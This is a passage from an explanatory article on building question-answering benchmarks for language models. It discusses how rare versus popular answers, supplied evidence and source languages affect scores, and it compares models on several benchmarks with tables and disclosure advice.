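| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.4% | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.2% | 19.3% |

Of the 26 models, 21 did better on the more common cases, but the largest gap was 5.3 points. The strongest models had small gaps or did slightly better on the rare cases. With only 226 common cases, though, the margin of error on GPT-5's difference is about 7 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

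The two groups may also differ less than their labels suggest. Doctors seldom publish reports on ordinary patients, so even the cases of common conditions had unusual features, such as unexpected symptoms or responses to treatment. Medical journals also publish many reports about rare diseases, so a disease that is rare among patients may not be rare in text.

The gaps are probably small mainly because the questions supply much of the evidence, including symptoms, scans and test results. A model can recall who designed the Varsey lighthouse only if it has stored that fact, but it can find Tomas Ekdahl's name in a page it has been given just by reading, a skill it can learn from text about anything. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant article, its score on ECLeKTic rose from 34.5% to 94.3%, even though the article and the question were usually in different languages.

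Models can still need background knowledge when a question supplies evidence. One LiveClin question asks for the standard first chemotherapy for a bone cancer, which the patient's scans don't show. Weaker models may know less about treating rare diseases, which would fit their larger gaps.

The language of the evidence can also matter. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two Wikipedia articles about the same subject, one in English and one in another language. When only the non-English article contained the answer, the larger models found it about equally often with questions in either language, but three small open models did 12–18 points worse when the question was in English. When the researchers added a conflicting version of the fact to the English article, the models tended to follow the article in the question's language. A builder who supplies sources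 in two languages should therefore check that they agree.

### Starting from popular topics

Some benchmark builders choose popular topics because a test about obscure architects may be a poor measure of how well an agent handles the questions people usually ask. *iAgentBench* (Dammu, Roosta and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from topics that are getting a lot of attention. It takes candidates from GDELT, a database of world news, and favours those with wide coverage, but gives lower scores to terms that appear almost every day. News coverage is only a rough guide to what people look up, but it is probably a better one than a list of rare Wikidata entries.

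For each topic, software collects web pages and groups their claims into themes. A language model then writes a question that should require linking at least two themes, and a panel of three models checks it. Dammu and colleagues compared the results with those on SimpleQA. In the table, "with search" means the model received the first page of search results.

| Model | SimpleQA, no search | SimpleQA, with search | iAgentBench, no search | iAgentBench, with search |
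|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0% | 74.0% | 58.4% | 64.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 19.6% | 73.0% | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.2% | 70.0% | 43.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.4% | 65.7% | 35.6% | 53.2% |

Search added 48–61 points on SimpleQA but only 6–18 on iAgentBench. Dammu and colleagues conclude that finding evidence is not enough and that models are poor at combining it. They may be right, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.4% on iAgentBench with no evidence. Its training data may have covered the events, or it may have guessed plausible causes and outcomes. Either way, its score with search is a poor measure of how well it used the pages it retrieved. Comparing the two benchmarks also does not isolate the effect of popularity, because SimpleQA's writers chose questions that GPT-4 models got wrong.

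Questions about popular topics are closer to everyday use and can be checked against many sources, but models are more likely to know the answers already. Questions with rare answers protect better against this, but they are harder to verify and depend more on the search index. A benchmark builder who can include both kinds should report their scores separately. A model that does well only on the popular questions may be relying on memory, or its search tool may cover obscure pages poorly.

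### Guidance by purpose

How much a benchmark gains from rare answers depends on what it is meant to measure.

| Purpose | Where rare answers help | Where they distort | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search agents | Models are less likely to know the answer before searching | A thin index can look like poor searching | Closed-book scores, the search tool, and the share of questions it can reach |
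| Reading supplied documents | Models have to read instead of answering from memory | Models may lack background knowledge that the documents assume | Scores without the documents, and the documents' languages |
| Factual knowledge | They separate strong models that all know the common facts | Rare facts alone say little about everyday knowledge and may favour one region | Scores by popularity, region and type of entity |
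| Reasoning | Models are less likely to recognise the answer and skip the steps | A missing fact can look like a failure to reason | Which facts the question supplies and which the model must already know |

A search test should keep a rare answer only if a person can find it. For reading and reasoning tests, invented entities often work better than rare ones.

For tests of factual knowledge, a single average can be misleading because it depends on the mix of questions. A model that knows 90% of the common facts and 20% of the rare ones scores 55% on an evenly split set, but 76% if four-fifths of the questions are about common facts. The score also depends on the type of entity. Robertson and colleagues note that some types, such as fictional characters, often appear in descriptive text, so models may know more about them. A set of obscure characters could therefore be easier than a set of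 equally obscure villages.

Whatever the reason for choosing rare answers, a benchmark's report should state which entity had to be rare, which popularity signals and languages the builder used, when they collected the data, and what popularity cutoff they set. If they used search trends, they should name the anchor terms. They should also say how many independent sources each answer has and how many questions they dropped because sources disagreed.

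The iAgentBench release includes much of the evidence behind each question, such as the retrieved pages, the period they cover, the supporting claims and the judges' decisions. The builder of a private benchmark can publish the same kinds of evidence for its public sample and give an outside reviewer access to the rest.
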